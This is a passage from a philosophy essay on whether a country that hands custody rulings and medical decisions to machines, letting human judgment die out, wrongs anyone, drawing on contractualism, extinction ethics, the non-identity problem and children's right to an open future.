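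The defender can also appeal to Mill's idea that a person's life goes better when they develop the power to judge. If he is right, the people of year 100 may have worse lives without ever noticing. The loss would then be bad for them, if we can compare their lives with ones in which they learned to judge. So someone can think the loss is bad and still reject impersonal value, but they may then need a theory of well-being on which a contented person can be missing something important.

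### Attachment and bias

People often prefer what they have simply because they have it. In an experiment published in 1989, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a large chocolate bar, then offered to let them swap. About nine in ten of each group kept what they had. When he let a third group choose freely, 56% took the mug. The students' preferences seem to have depended largely on which object they were given. Psychologists call a general preference for the way things are status quo bias, and our regret at losing judgment may be an example of it.

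In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias. When someone thinks a change in one direction would be bad, Bostrom and Ord ask whether a change in the opposite direction would be good. Someone who thinks both would be bad has to explain why things happen to be just right as they are. Imagine a second country, where machines have always decided hard cases. A reformer there proposes to train human judges, which would cost £1 per citizen and add 100 badly decided cases a year. If we would reject her plan but insist on keeping human judges in the test case, where the expense and the number of bad decisions are the same, we have to explain why.

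Cohen's answer is that the first country has an old practice to lose and the second does not. This reasoning is sound if his view is correct, but it will hardly persuade someone who doubts that view. A better reply is that the second country would *gain* something valuable if its people learned to judge, even if they had to give up too much to do so. Anyone who believes this values judging itself, and not just the fact that we already do it.

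Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, accepts that the conservative attitude comes from a natural tendency to form attachments, sometimes to things of no great value. Quigley thinks a moderate amount of it is justified, because people who are always looking for something better may be less happy than people who are content with what they have. A man who is ready to leave his wife for a slightly wittier woman is an example. This gives Martin a respectable reason for his loyalty. But it concerns the happiness of people who have attachments, and Quigley thinks that conservative reasons fade as attachments do, so on this account there would be little left to regret by year 100.

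### Successors and pastimes

Perhaps other practices will replace judging, as photography replaced much of portrait painting. People in the test case train for other work, and some of it may have excellent internal goods. But photographers still need an eye for a face and still decide which picture is best. If people set the standards of the new practices and apply them to hard cases, some human judgment survives. If machines apply the standards, people probably won't be taking part in practices of the kind MacIntyre had in mind. This doesn't show, though, that judging has to survive in courts and hospitals.

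Judging might also survive as a pastime. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but people still play for pleasure. Leila could set up an evening club where members argue over old custody cases. They would weigh the reasons on each side, but their conclusions wouldn't change where any child lives. Someone might think this an improvement, and compare it to fencing, which keeps up the skills of swordsmanship without killing anyone. People who value those skills don't want duelling brought back.

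The members could, however, agree to let one of them settle their real quarrels, such as who should pay for a broken window or whether to expel a man who keeps insulting the others. That person would have to decide, give reasons and face the people who lost. This would be human judgment in the full sense, though on a small scale. If enough clubs did the same, the country would keep some of its judgment without sending a single family to a worse court. Preventing the loss might therefore require fairly little sacrifice, but the loss would be no less bad if nobody prevented it.

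## What does the debate about human extinction show?

Philosophers have already asked whether human extinction, a much larger loss, would wrong anyone. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die whether or not humanity survives, so their deaths may not fully explain why extinction would be so terrible. Some philosophers point to the happy lives that extinction would prevent, while others think humanity itself is worth conserving.

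The puzzle is clearest when people choose extinction. Suppose everyone on Earth freely decides to have no children, and the last people die comfortably at ninety. Anyone who thinks this would be wrong has to explain whom it would wrong, or how it could be wrong without wronging anyone. The test case raises the same problem, because there too the living freely bring human judgment to an end.

### What a contractualist can object to

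Much of this debate relies on contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject, on their own behalf, any principle that allowed it. For example, to decide whether landlords may enter their tenants' flats without warning, we compare a tenant's objection to a principle that allows it with a landlord's objection to one that forbids it. If the tenant's objection is stronger, it is wrong for a landlord to enter without warning.

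*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) describes two limits on these objections. Nobody can reject a principle by appealing to impersonal values, for example by saying that it would leave the world less beautiful. And only the reasons of individuals count, which Scanlon takes to mean that people can't add their complaints together. He imagines Jones, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering agonising electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none has a complaint as serious as his, so the station should rescue him.

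This changes the dispute between Martin and the 100 families who would suffer bad decisions if the courts kept enough human judges. A contractualist compares his complaint with each family's separately, so the number of families no longer counts against him. He would probably still lose, because sending a child to the wrong home seems worse than ending a judge's career. But contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. If each family's complaint is only that it faces an extra one-in-twenty chance of a bad decision, Martin's complaint may be stronger.

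### Four reasons against extinction

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. Millions of people who could have lived never would.
2. Civilisation and rational life would come to an end.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. It would also traumatise them psychologically.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only the third and fourth.

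According to Beard and Kaczmarek, she argues against the first that we can wrong only people who exist at some time. If we follow a principle that allows us not to create someone, that person never exists to bear its burden. She also argues that existence isn't one of a person's interests, because a person must exist to have interests. And if people we never created could object, she says, almost everything we do might be wrong, since even ordinary activities affect who is born.

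The second reason fails because it is impersonal. A universe without science or music may be poorer, but after extinction nobody would live in it. The other two reasons concern people who exist and suffer. So a government that could have stopped an asteroid but didn't try would wrong the people it killed, while the generation that chose to have no children would wrong nobody if its members did not suffer.

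### The same reasons in the test case

The first reason doesn't apply to the test case, because people there go on having children. Someone who cares only about the number of happy lives might even prefer that country to ours. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that extinction need not be bad overall, because large enough benefits to the present generation could make up for the loss of future lives. By that reasoning, the country in the test case seems to gain much and lose little. But Da Silva uses "utility" for whatever is valuable in life, and if that includes being able to judge, the loss of judgment has to be weighed against the country's gains.

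The third reason supports letting machines decide. A patient who would die because a human doctor chose the wrong treatment could reasonably reject a principle that required human doctors to choose.

The fourth gives Martin a possible complaint. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that if we knew humanity would die out soon after our own deaths, much of what we do would seem pointless to us. Martin may feel this way about the careful rulings he wrote for later judges to learn from. His distress counts, but the old baker was distressed too. Ruth could reasonably reject a principle that forbade people to leave a practice whenever leaving would upset those who stayed, because it would have required her to remain a judge for life.

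The remaining reason is the loss of rational life and civilisation. It most resembles the loss of judgment, and it is one of the two reasons a contractualist can't use. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that humanity could end while human beings lived on. She imagines a virus that destroys people's ability to reason, or a dependence on technology so deep that they lose their intelligence. In either case, they can no longer manage complex language, art or science. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so in her view it has ended.

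The people in the test case have lost much less, since they still write novels and prove theorems. If they later lost those abilities too, they would at some point reach the condition Finneron-Burns describes, but we can't tell from her definition when. She accepts a similar vagueness about how many people would have to survive a catastrophe for humanity to continue.

Her definition also affects whether a machine could carry on what people have stopped doing. Nick Bostrom counts any intelligent life that originated on Earth as humanity, and Toby Ord would include any new moral agents that we create. Someone who agreed with them might say that judging survives in Daniel's courtroom if the machine there is the right kind of agent. Finneron-Burns thinks it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without human beings than for humanity to go extinct. Following the philosopher Bernard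 Williams, she suggests that it may matter *to us* that our own kind does these things, even if it doesn't matter to the cosmos. This explains why Martin doesn't regard the machine as his successor, though people in year 100 might not share his feeling.

### Humanity's own value

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has *final value*, which means it is valuable for its own sake and not just because it is useful to someone. He argues that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity into the future. This view is close to value conservatism, and it doesn't require us to create as many happy people as we can.

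Frick thinks humanity has special value because of abilities such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and the making of art and science. He wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state. In one of his examples, each generation dies and vanishes without a trace before the next is born. Human beings continue to exist, but they have lost their history, their traditions and the bond between parents and children. The people of year 100 still have all of these in most of their lives, but in judging they are like Frick's isolated generations, because nobody who has exercised judgment can teach them.

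Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. Admiring a forest doesn't commit us to making more forests, but we do have to keep planting trees in it, because the old ones die. Likewise, valuing judging doesn't commit us to having more people who can do it, but we do have to train new people to replace those who die. A country that gave Martin a medal but closed his training course would honor his judgment without training anyone to replace him.

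Frick's argument applies only partly to the test case, because he is writing about humanity as a whole, which could lose one ability and keep most of its value. Sensitivity to moral reasons is on his list, and deciding a custody case takes a lot of it. But so does deciding whether to forgive a husband, which people in the test case still do for themselves. If Frick is right, humanity becomes somewhat less valuable when people stop judging. The country then has a reason to keep people judging, but it doesn't owe this to anyone.

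A contractualist can accept this. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what we owe to each other, which he thought was one part of morality. He noted that people also call it immoral to neglect one's talents or wantonly destroy works of nature, even when this deprives nobody else of anything. Such criticism can be fair even if nobody is wronged. A people that lost an ability through laziness would be open to it, like a gifted man who never bothers to practise. The country in the test case is easier to excuse, because it gave up judging to get better treatment and fairer rulings.

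Scanlon also thinks that what we owe to each other normally takes priority over other values. If a family can reasonably demand the better decision, the country can't deny them that decision for the sake of humanity's final value. But impersonal values can still affect how strong a personal complaint is. Martin has more reason to object to losing his work than a man who must give up counting the bricks in his garden wall, because judging is more worthwhile.

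Derek Parfit suggested that this makes contractualism trivial, since it then explains only the part of morality that fits it. That is a serious worry if we want a complete theory of right and wrong. It matters less here, because we can still use contractualism to work out when someone has a complaint. But because it leaves impersonal reasons out of what we owe to each other, we can't use it to prove that there are no such reasons.

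### People who are never born

Beard and Kaczmarek think Finneron-Burns dismisses the first of her four reasons too quickly. They draw on Parfit's idea, in his last paper, that a good life can be *good for* the person who lives it without being *better for* them than never existing. People have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. So if we don't create someone who would have been glad to be alive, we have failed to do something good for them, and a contractualist could count that as a ground for complaint.

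They support this with the case of a life so miserable that it is worse than nothing. Most people think we would wrong someone by knowingly creating such a life, so an interest can matter even when it depends on whether the person exists. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, add that we are grateful to people such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who helped to avert a nuclear war during a false alarm. Many of us would never have been born if that war had happened, so we can't say that he left us better off than we would have been, but our gratitude doesn't seem misplaced.

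These examples make it plausible that existence can benefit people, but they don't show that anyone has a complaint about missing that benefit. The miserable person who complains and the people who thank Petrov all exist, whereas a person we never create can neither complain nor thank anyone. Beard and Kaczmarek claim only that contractualists are free to count possible people, and add that the claims of existing people could take priority. Giving existing people priority would also answer the worry that everything we do might be wrong.

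Even if they are right, their argument doesn't restore the first reason in the test case, where people are still being born. But it may help in another way, because if people can have a complaint about not being given something good, even when they are no worse off, the people of year 100 might complain that nobody taught them to judge.

### A debt to the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard also argue, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), that extinction would wrong our forebears even if everyone alive agreed to it. They say our forebears gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for the good of posterity, and that extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

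Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael, even though he never promised to stay sober. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that when someone reasonably makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, so that another person can achieve some greater good, the beneficiary wrongs them by failing to promote that good.

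People have made sacrifices of this kind for human judgment. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn of unlawful assembly. The court locked the jurors up without food, then fined them for their verdict. One juror, Edward Bushel, refused to pay and stayed in prison for weeks, until a higher court ruled that judges couldn't punish jurors for their verdicts. If the country in the test case had its own Bushel, he might still have a complaint even if everyone alive consented. He would also meet Finneron-Burns's condition for being someone we can wrong, because he once existed.

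Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what realising the benefits of a sacrifice involves. She also argues that without a prior agreement, we betray no one's trust. If you give your neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they have not betrayed your trust. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray the donor's trust but may be justified in doing so, because saving the money would require a sacrifice from them. In their view, the reasons the gift created matter, not the donor's wishes.

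That reply makes Bushel's complaint harder to establish. If he went to prison so that innocent people would go free, and the machines convict fewer innocent people than juries did, then the country has arguably built on his sacrifice. It has wasted part of that sacrifice only if it was also valuable, apart from the results, for citizens to reach the verdicts themselves. Most of the people who built the courts also have a much weaker claim than Bushel, because they did ordinary work for a salary.

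Kaczmarek and Beard also limit what the dead can ask of us. In their view, nobody can oblige a beneficiary to sacrifice more than the benefactor did. Losing a child through a bad ruling is surely worse than spending a few weeks in prison, so Bushel could hardly demand that parents accept that loss. But he could ask the country to pay for Leila's lessons, which would cost very little.

In one respect, the argument works better for the loss of judgment than for extinction. Finneron-Burns objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume, without support, that people benefit from coming into existence. The argument doesn't need that assumption in the test case, because the people there exist anyway and could use what Bushel left them.

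### Somebody is still there

After extinction nobody is left to complain, so Finneron-Burns can set aside the people who are never born. But in year 100 of the test case, 50 million people live with the results of the handover. Suppose a machine decides that a woman's son will live with his father. She can read old rulings, but she can't ask anyone who has decided a custody case whether the decision was fair, and she couldn't train to decide such cases herself.

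Extinction would leave nobody to live without civilisation, so the loss of civilisation is an impersonal reason against it. In the test case, people live on without human judgment, and a contractualist can ask how that affects each of them. It is a further question whether people born after the handover began can complain about it, since the choices behind it may also have affected who was born.

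Their presence also strengthens the case for the machines. Extinction can't improve the lives of people who never exist, but the woman in year 100 may be alive only because a machine chose her cancer treatment. We have to weigh any complaint she makes about the loss of judgment against what she and others have gained from the machines.

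## Can people be wronged by choices that also decided who would be born?

Ivy is born in year 110 of the test case, when nobody alive can teach her to decide a hard case. She might blame the people who handed their decisions to machines and closed the training courses between year 0 and year 20. But if they had kept deciding for themselves, different couples would have met and had different children, and Ivy would probably not exist. This is the non-identity problem. It is hard to say that a choice made her worse off if she would not have existed without it.

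### Two catastrophes

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit compares two catastrophes. In one, a lazy technician doesn't check a tank of buried nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born either way, so the technician has plainly made things worse for them. It is no excuse that they didn't exist when he neglected the tank. If I leave a man-trap on my land and it maims a five-year-old ten years later, I am to blame even though the child wasn't born when I left it there.

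In the other case, a community chooses between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least two centuries. The community picks the Risky Policy, which gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for those two centuries but brings dangers afterwards. A similar catastrophe follows. Parfit argues that this choice was worse for nobody:

1. A child conceived at a different time would have been a different child.
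2. The two policies would affect the details of people's lives, so people would marry different partners or conceive their children at different times.
3. These differences would spread until, after two centuries, nobody alive would have been born under both policies.
4. The victims' lives are worth living, despite the catastrophe.
5. So the Risky Policy was not worse for the victims than the safe one, under which they would never have lived.

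Small events can change who is born. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which shut down television an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that more than a million babies may have been born because of the Erasmus student exchange programme.

Handing over judgment would affect who is born at least as much. A machine that decides custody might send a child to live with her mother, and the father might move to the same town and meet his second wife there. A machine at a clinic might detect cancer in a woman of thirty, who goes on to have two sons. Young people who would have studied law would train for something else and meet different partners. These couples' children would then marry people who would otherwise have married someone else. In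 *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, Adams (1989) reports Parfit's suggestion that within three centuries of a major policy, everyone alive would be someone who would not have been born without it. Adams guesses that it would take much less time.

In *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, Wolf rejects the first step of Parfit's argument. Wolf thinks our criteria for who counts as the same person are too vague for such fine distinctions, so the same child could have been born either healthy or impaired. This is fairly plausible if a couple waits only two months to conceive. It is much harder to believe that Ivy would have been the same person with different parents and grandparents.

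### Parfit's answer

Some people conclude that the Risky Policy wasn't wrong, because they think a choice can't be wrong if we know it will be worse for no one. Parfit rejects this, and is inclined to think the objection to the Risky Policy is just as strong as the objection to the technician's laziness. This position is now called the no-difference view.

Parfit compares two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a condition that would handicap their children, and treat it. The other would test women who hope to conceive, and advise those with a different condition to wait two months until it has passed. Under either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born healthy rather than handicapped, but there is money for only one. If the government cancels the pregnancy tests, 1,000 people born each year can say that they would otherwise have been healthy. Nobody can say this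 if it cancels the other programme, because if the women had waited, they would have had different children. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile.

To explain this judgment, Parfit proposes an impersonal principle that when the same number of people will live either way, it is bad if they are worse off than the people who might have lived instead. He admits that he has no adequate reply to people who reject it. He also says he would be tempted to hide the non-identity problem from them, in case they stopped caring about the distant future.

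If Parfit is right, the loss of judgment could be bad even if Ivy has no complaint. But his principle doesn't clearly show that the loss is bad in the test case. To apply it, we have to compare Ivy with someone who would have lived in year 110 if the country had gone on judging. That person could have learned to decide a hard case, but would also have been more likely to die of a cancer that a doctor missed. Ivy is worse off only if the ability to judge is worth more to a person than everything the machines provide. Parfit also restricts the principle to cases in which the same number of people would live either way, and the machines have probably changed how many people there are.

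### A project to be loyal to

Adams thinks Parfit turns to impersonal principles too readily. He changes the first medical programme so that it tests eleven-year-olds for a disease that will handicap them after puberty unless doctors treat it in time. He thinks most of us would put these children ahead of the women who hope to conceive, unless the women's programme was much more efficient. The children already belong to our moral community, and it seems to matter that they in particular would suffer.

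He also doubts that we can rank whole futures containing different people as better or worse. He would rather start by thinking of humanity's future as a project, or network of projects, that people share. It includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just society, our interest in our grandchildren's lives, and particular cultural traditions. We owe this project some loyalty, and its continuity matters in addition to how well people live at each moment. So the country may have acted badly by breaking off a very old tradition, even if people in year 110 live as well as anyone born in their place would have.

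This avoids Parfit's awkward comparison, but Adams's project also includes the hope of a more just society, and the country gave up judging partly to get fairer rulings. Adams's view also doesn't give Ivy a complaint of her own, because loyalty to a project looks more like an undirected duty than something the people of year 0 owed her.

### The refused ticket

James Woodward's *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) argues that an act can wrong a particular person by violating his rights, even if it doesn't make him worse off. Suppose an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated his right to equal treatment. If Smith can complain about the refusal, perhaps Ivy can complain about the handover even though it didn't make her worse off.

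Parfit discusses a similar case. A drunk driver injures you and you lose a leg, which keeps you out of a war in which you would have died. The driver is still to blame, because he couldn't have known about the war. Like the airline, he was only lucky that his act wasn't worse for his victim, whereas those who choose the Risky Policy can know in advance that it won't be worse for its victims.

However, luck may not be what matters. Harman's *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004) describes a man who suffered terribly in a Nazi concentration camp but gained so much understanding from it that his life went better overall. He doesn't wish it had never happened. Harman holds that it would have been wrong to imprison him even if the Nazis had foreseen this, and that seems clearly right.

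The prisoner still differs from Ivy, because the Nazis could have respected his rights by leaving him alone, whereas the people of year 0 could not have given Ivy her lessons. She would not have existed if they had kept judging. Woodward replies that we shouldn't do things that will leave us with duties we can't meet. A man who promises to drive two friends to the airport at the same hour wrongs the one he leaves behind, even though he couldn't have driven both.

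Harman finds Woodward's list of rights somewhat arbitrary. He thinks people have no right to keep an arm if a surgeon must remove it to save their lives, but do have a right not to be poisoned by nuclear waste, even if they could not have existed without it. Adams also doubts that rights extend as far as Woodward says. But Woodward's examples persuade him that we may sometimes owe a person compensation for harm caused by an act, even if she would never have existed without that act.

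### Whoever fills the role

Rahul Kumar offers a contractualist version of the complaint. He thinks moral principles generally apply to types of people in types of situation, just as we can say what an employer owes an employee without knowing who either of them is. A person can complain if others don't treat her as they should treat someone of her type. So if each generation owes some teaching to whoever comes next, Ivy can complain simply because she came next. Finneron-Burns, who denied that we can wrong people who never exist, supports Kumar's view about future people who will exist.

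D. Valeska Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, objects that a general description may hide what matters to the actual person. Suppose a health service must choose between an excellent, expensive treatment for a painful disease and a cheaper, less effective one. Each works only for patients with certain medical characteristics, and no patient could benefit from both. If we think only of "future patients", the service seems to let them down by choosing the cheaper treatment. But a woman whom only the cheaper treatment can help has every reason to want it, so her supposed objection disappears once we describe her accurately.

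Ivy's objection may disappear in the same way when we add that she wouldn't have existed in a country that kept on judging. For a contractualist, people must object on their own behalf, and Valeska Martin concludes that Ivy's objection would be on behalf of her type. In *Contractualism, Person-Affecting Wrongness and the Non-identity Problem* (2018), Katz accepts that reasoning about general principles avoids the non-identity problem, but argues that it shows only that an act is impersonally wrong. These criticisms are serious because they concern the weakest part of the comparison with employment. An employee can usually say that a safer factory would have been better for *her*, which Ivy can't say of a country where she wouldn't have existed.

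### Harm without a comparison

Harman rejects the counterfactual account of harm and holds that an act harms someone if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed without it. A surgeon who removes your appendix harms you by cutting you open, but is right to do so because you would otherwise suffer more and die.

Harman can therefore condemn a policy like the one Parfit describes. Suppose a country adopts lax rules on radioactive waste, and people later die young from cancer. These people would never have existed without the policy, so they owe it every good thing in their lives. But under stricter rules, other people would have enjoyed similar benefits without the cancers. The country has harmed people merely to spare itself some inconvenience. Harman thinks the reasons against harming people are strong enough that the benefits of existence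 don't excuse the harm.

If harm need not involve a comparison with another life the victim could have led, we need some other standard. Harman suggests a healthy bodily state, and she also counts severe emotional problems as harms. Ivy is healthy, well fed and probably cheerful. She lacks the skill to decide a difficult custody case, but so do most people now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broader standard, under which we harm a person if we cause her to fall below a threshold and so to be worse off than she ought to be. That could cover Ivy, but only if she ought to have had the chance to learn the skill, which depends on what children are owed.

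Seana Shiffrin, who also defines harm without a comparison, distinguishes between rescuing people and giving them extra benefits. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), she imagines a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane as gifts for the people below. One bar breaks a man's arm. The gold benefits him far more than the injury harms him, but the rich man was wrong to take that risk without the injured man's consent. By contrast, a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save his life.

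The country in the test case might compare itself to the rescuer, since its machines catch cancers and prevent bad rulings. That would justify using the machines, but not so easily closing every course, because the country could have used the machines and still kept a few courses open.

### Would Ivy waive her right?

Even if Ivy had a right to be taught, perhaps we should treat her as having waived it. She may be glad to be alive, and if she could have chosen between living without the lessons and never living at all, she would surely have given up the lessons.

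The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this doesn't settle whether anyone wronged her. She can have a complaint about how she came into the world without wishing she had never existed, just as Harman's prisoner can condemn the Nazis without wishing his past undone. A tenant can likewise object to her landlord walking in without asking, even if she would have said yes.

But the landlord could have asked, whereas nobody could have asked Ivy. Doctors have to rely on what an unconscious patient would want, and it is reasonable to do something similar for people who don't exist yet. The objection therefore carries some weight against a right that its holder can waive. A strict will theorist doesn't need the objection. On that theory, Ivy had no rights against people who died before her birth, because she never had any control over their duties.

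If someone could have had both her life and her lessons, there is no reason to think she would waive her right. So it matters when she was born and whose conduct she is complaining about.

### Three dates of birth

Compare Ivy with Clara, born a year before the first step, and Tom, born in year 30.

| Born | Could anyone teach them? | Who might have wronged them? | Does non-identity block the complaint? |
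|---|---|---|---|
| Year −1 (Clara) | Yes. She is 21 when the last course closes | The institutions that closed their courses, and the state that let them | No. She existed before the first step |
| Year 30 (Tom) | Yes. The youngest trained judges are 53 when he turns 18 | Those who closed the courses before his birth, and those who could have taught him afterwards | Yes for the closures, if they affected who was born. No for the failure to teach him |
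| Year 110 (Ivy) | No. The last trained judges have died | Those who let the skill die out | Yes, unless Woodward, Kumar or the defenders of non-comparative harm are right |

Clara's complaint avoids the non-identity problem, but it could still fail. The machines may have given her a better life than she would otherwise have had. If so, she needs Woodward's point that a right can be violated without leaving the person worse off. She also has to show that somebody owed her the training.

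Tom probably owes his existence to the handover, so he is in Ivy's position if he complains about the closures themselves. He has a better complaint about what happened when he was 18. Many people could still have taught him then, and nothing they did could affect whether he was born. If they refused, or if the state wouldn't pay them, he can say that he himself could have learned to judge. He is like Adams's eleven-year-olds, whom doctors could still treat.

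Some of the closures before his birth may also be open to complaint. One council's decision to close its course in year 15 probably changed few births in distant towns at first, so many children born there soon afterwards would have existed anyway. But the council can argue that its own closure hardly mattered. The handover as a whole made an enormous difference, but it also changed who was born. So the more a choice contributed to the loss, the less sure people born in those years can be that they would have existed without it.

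### A chain of teachers

Tom's complaint suggests that a country could preserve judgment without owing anything to the unborn. Adults would owe lessons to children who already exist, and those children would grow up to owe the same to the next. The economist Richard Howarth called this a "chain of obligation" between overlapping generations. Each generation would have to teach the next well enough for it to teach in turn. If they all did, someone would eventually teach Ivy, although nobody in year 0 owed her anything.

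Parfit's position leaves room for such duties. His claim that identity makes no difference covers only our general duties to benefit people and not to harm them. He excludes duties that come from special relations between particular people, such as promises, friendship and political representation. The duties of parents and teachers to the children they are raising or teaching seem to be of this kind.

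Carey (2022) argues in *Circumventing the Non-identity Problem* that people have a strong interest in being able to choose to raise a child with a good chance of a flourishing life, even if they never have children. If judging is part of such a life, the adults who didn't teach Tom also deprived him of the chance to raise a daughter who could judge. This complaint belongs to Tom, who exists, and it doesn't depend on which daughter he has.

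The country can still repair the chain for some time after Clara's generation misses its lessons. Suppose that people can teach until they are 80 and that pupils finish at 25, as they did before. The last people to learn were born in year −5 and turn 80 in year 75, so the last child they could fully train would be born in year 50. Tom is born before then, so he can learn from somebody 35 years older than he is.

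After that the chain breaks. A child born in year 60 is only fifteen when the last teachers stop. Her parents can't teach her what they never learned, and we can't blame them for that. The old judges may have wronged Clara and Tom by not teaching them, but on this argument they never owed Ivy anything. A generation that fails to teach wrongs the people it should have taught, but those born too late suffer the same loss without being wronged.

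The chain can also break because people don't want to learn. Suppose a course offers Clara a place when she is 18, but she chooses to become an engineer instead. The teachers have arguably done all they owed her. If everyone her age makes the same choice, Tom will have fewer people to learn from, but he won't be born for another thirteen years, and their career choices help decide who is born. Clara could one day have taught some of the children who were already alive, but it would be strange to say that a particular five-year-old had a claim on her to become a judge. At most, her generation as a whole owed it to those children to have somebody learn.

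Carey notes that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks a form of the problem persists even when generations overlap. Gradual decline is one way this could happen. If each generation passes on nine-tenths of what it knows, the fifth generation after the first will have 59% of the original skill and the tenth will have 35%. Each child learns only slightly less than her teachers knew, so none has much to complain about.

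Carey accepts that duties to living people probably aren't our strongest reasons to care about people born later. In his example, Albert decides not to steal from Betty because he has promised Charlie that he won't. Albert does the right thing but overlooks what he owes Betty. Similarly, a country that taught Tom only for the sake of Tom and his daughter would benefit Ivy greatly without recognising any duty to her.

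Ivy may still have a claim against people who are alive. Suppose the old records are good enough for determined adults in year 115 to start relearning how to judge, perhaps by settling small disputes themselves and learning from their mistakes. Ivy is five, and they could teach her what they had discovered by the time she grew up. If they don't try, the non-identity problem doesn't excuse them, because she already exists. But they could reply that nobody had taught them either.

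## Can people be owed a capacity they never had?

Suppose Ivy would have been born whatever the people of year 0 had decided, so that the non-identity problem doesn't arise. She still grows up in a country where nobody can decide a hard custody case. At thirty she is healthy, enjoys her work and has never wished to be a judge. It isn't obvious that she lacks anything important, and even less obvious that somebody owed it to her.

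### Losing a skill and never having it

Ruth knows what she gave up, and she may miss deciding cases as a man who goes blind at forty misses his children's faces. A man blind from birth has no such memories. But if a cheap operation would have given him sight as a baby, and the hospital didn't bother to perform it, he has a serious complaint even if he is content. So people can have a complaint about a capacity they never had, at least when it matters as much as sight.

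Ivy can't easily say that she is worse off than she was, or than she would have been, so she has to argue that she falls below some minimum that everyone is owed. But falling below a minimum can't be the only way to be harmed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thief steals a rich man's new convertible, which clearly harms him but leaves him far above any sensible minimum. One solution is to say that we harm people if we leave them either below the minimum or worse off than they would otherwise have been. This counts the theft as a harm and still lets Ivy appeal to the minimum.

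It is hard to say where the minimum lies. If it depends on what other people of her time have, Ivy doesn't fall below it, because none of her neighbours can judge either. The encyclopedia's objection to this view is that any condition would then be acceptable as long as everyone shared it. If the minimum depends on what earlier generations had, Ivy does fall below it, but so do people who take the train and never learned to ride, if their ancestors were all superb riders. The encyclopedia's preferred minimum is absolute and based on needs such as food, without which nobody can have even a minimally good life. Ivy can plainly have a minimally good life without deciding custody cases, so she falls below the minimum only if it is set higher than this.

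She also needs someone who had a duty to help her reach it. A retired judge who never meets Tom leaves him exactly as he would have been without her, so it would be odd to say the judge harmed him. If she wronged him, it was by withholding lessons he was entitled to, as the hospital withheld the operation.

### The child's right to an open future

One well-known account of what children are entitled to grew out of a dispute about Amish schooling, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1972. A county court had fined three fathers $5 each for not sending their children to school after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen, though state law required attendance until sixteen. The fathers believed that high school would endanger their children's salvation, and their churches taught teenagers farming and housekeeping at home.

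Wisconsin argued that some of these children might later leave the community and be unprepared for life outside it. The Supreme Court thought this was speculative and ruled for the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. It reasoned that another year or two of school might be necessary to prepare a child for life as most Americans lived it, but would do little to prepare a child for life on an Amish farm. The Court also refused to assume that the majority was right and the Amish were wrong.

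By this standard, Ivy's schools did well, because they prepared her for the country she lives in. But Justice William O. Douglas, who dissented in part, thought the ruling put at risk "the future of the student, not the future of the parents". According to Oyez, Oyez, Oh Yay, a website about the Court's landmark cases, he accepted the result for Frieda Yoder, who had testified about her own views, but not for the two children who hadn't testified. Nobody asked Ivy for her views either. She also has fewer ways out than an Amish teenager, who could leave home as an adult and find a college in the next town.

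Joel Feinberg discussed the Amish cases in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He said that adults must hold in trust the rights that children can't exercise yet, such as the rights to choose their own religion, work and partners. If someone cuts off a two-month-old baby's legs, he violates the baby's right to walk down the street, although the baby couldn't have walked anywhere for months. Adults can likewise violate a child's later right to choose by closing off important options before she is old enough to want them.

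Millum argues in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that this reasoning fails. The baby already has a right not to be maimed, which would explain our horror even if he were never going to walk. A right to choose later also doesn't protect the choice now. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what they decide at the time. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she has his permission, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A small child hasn't yet made any autonomous decisions for others to respect.

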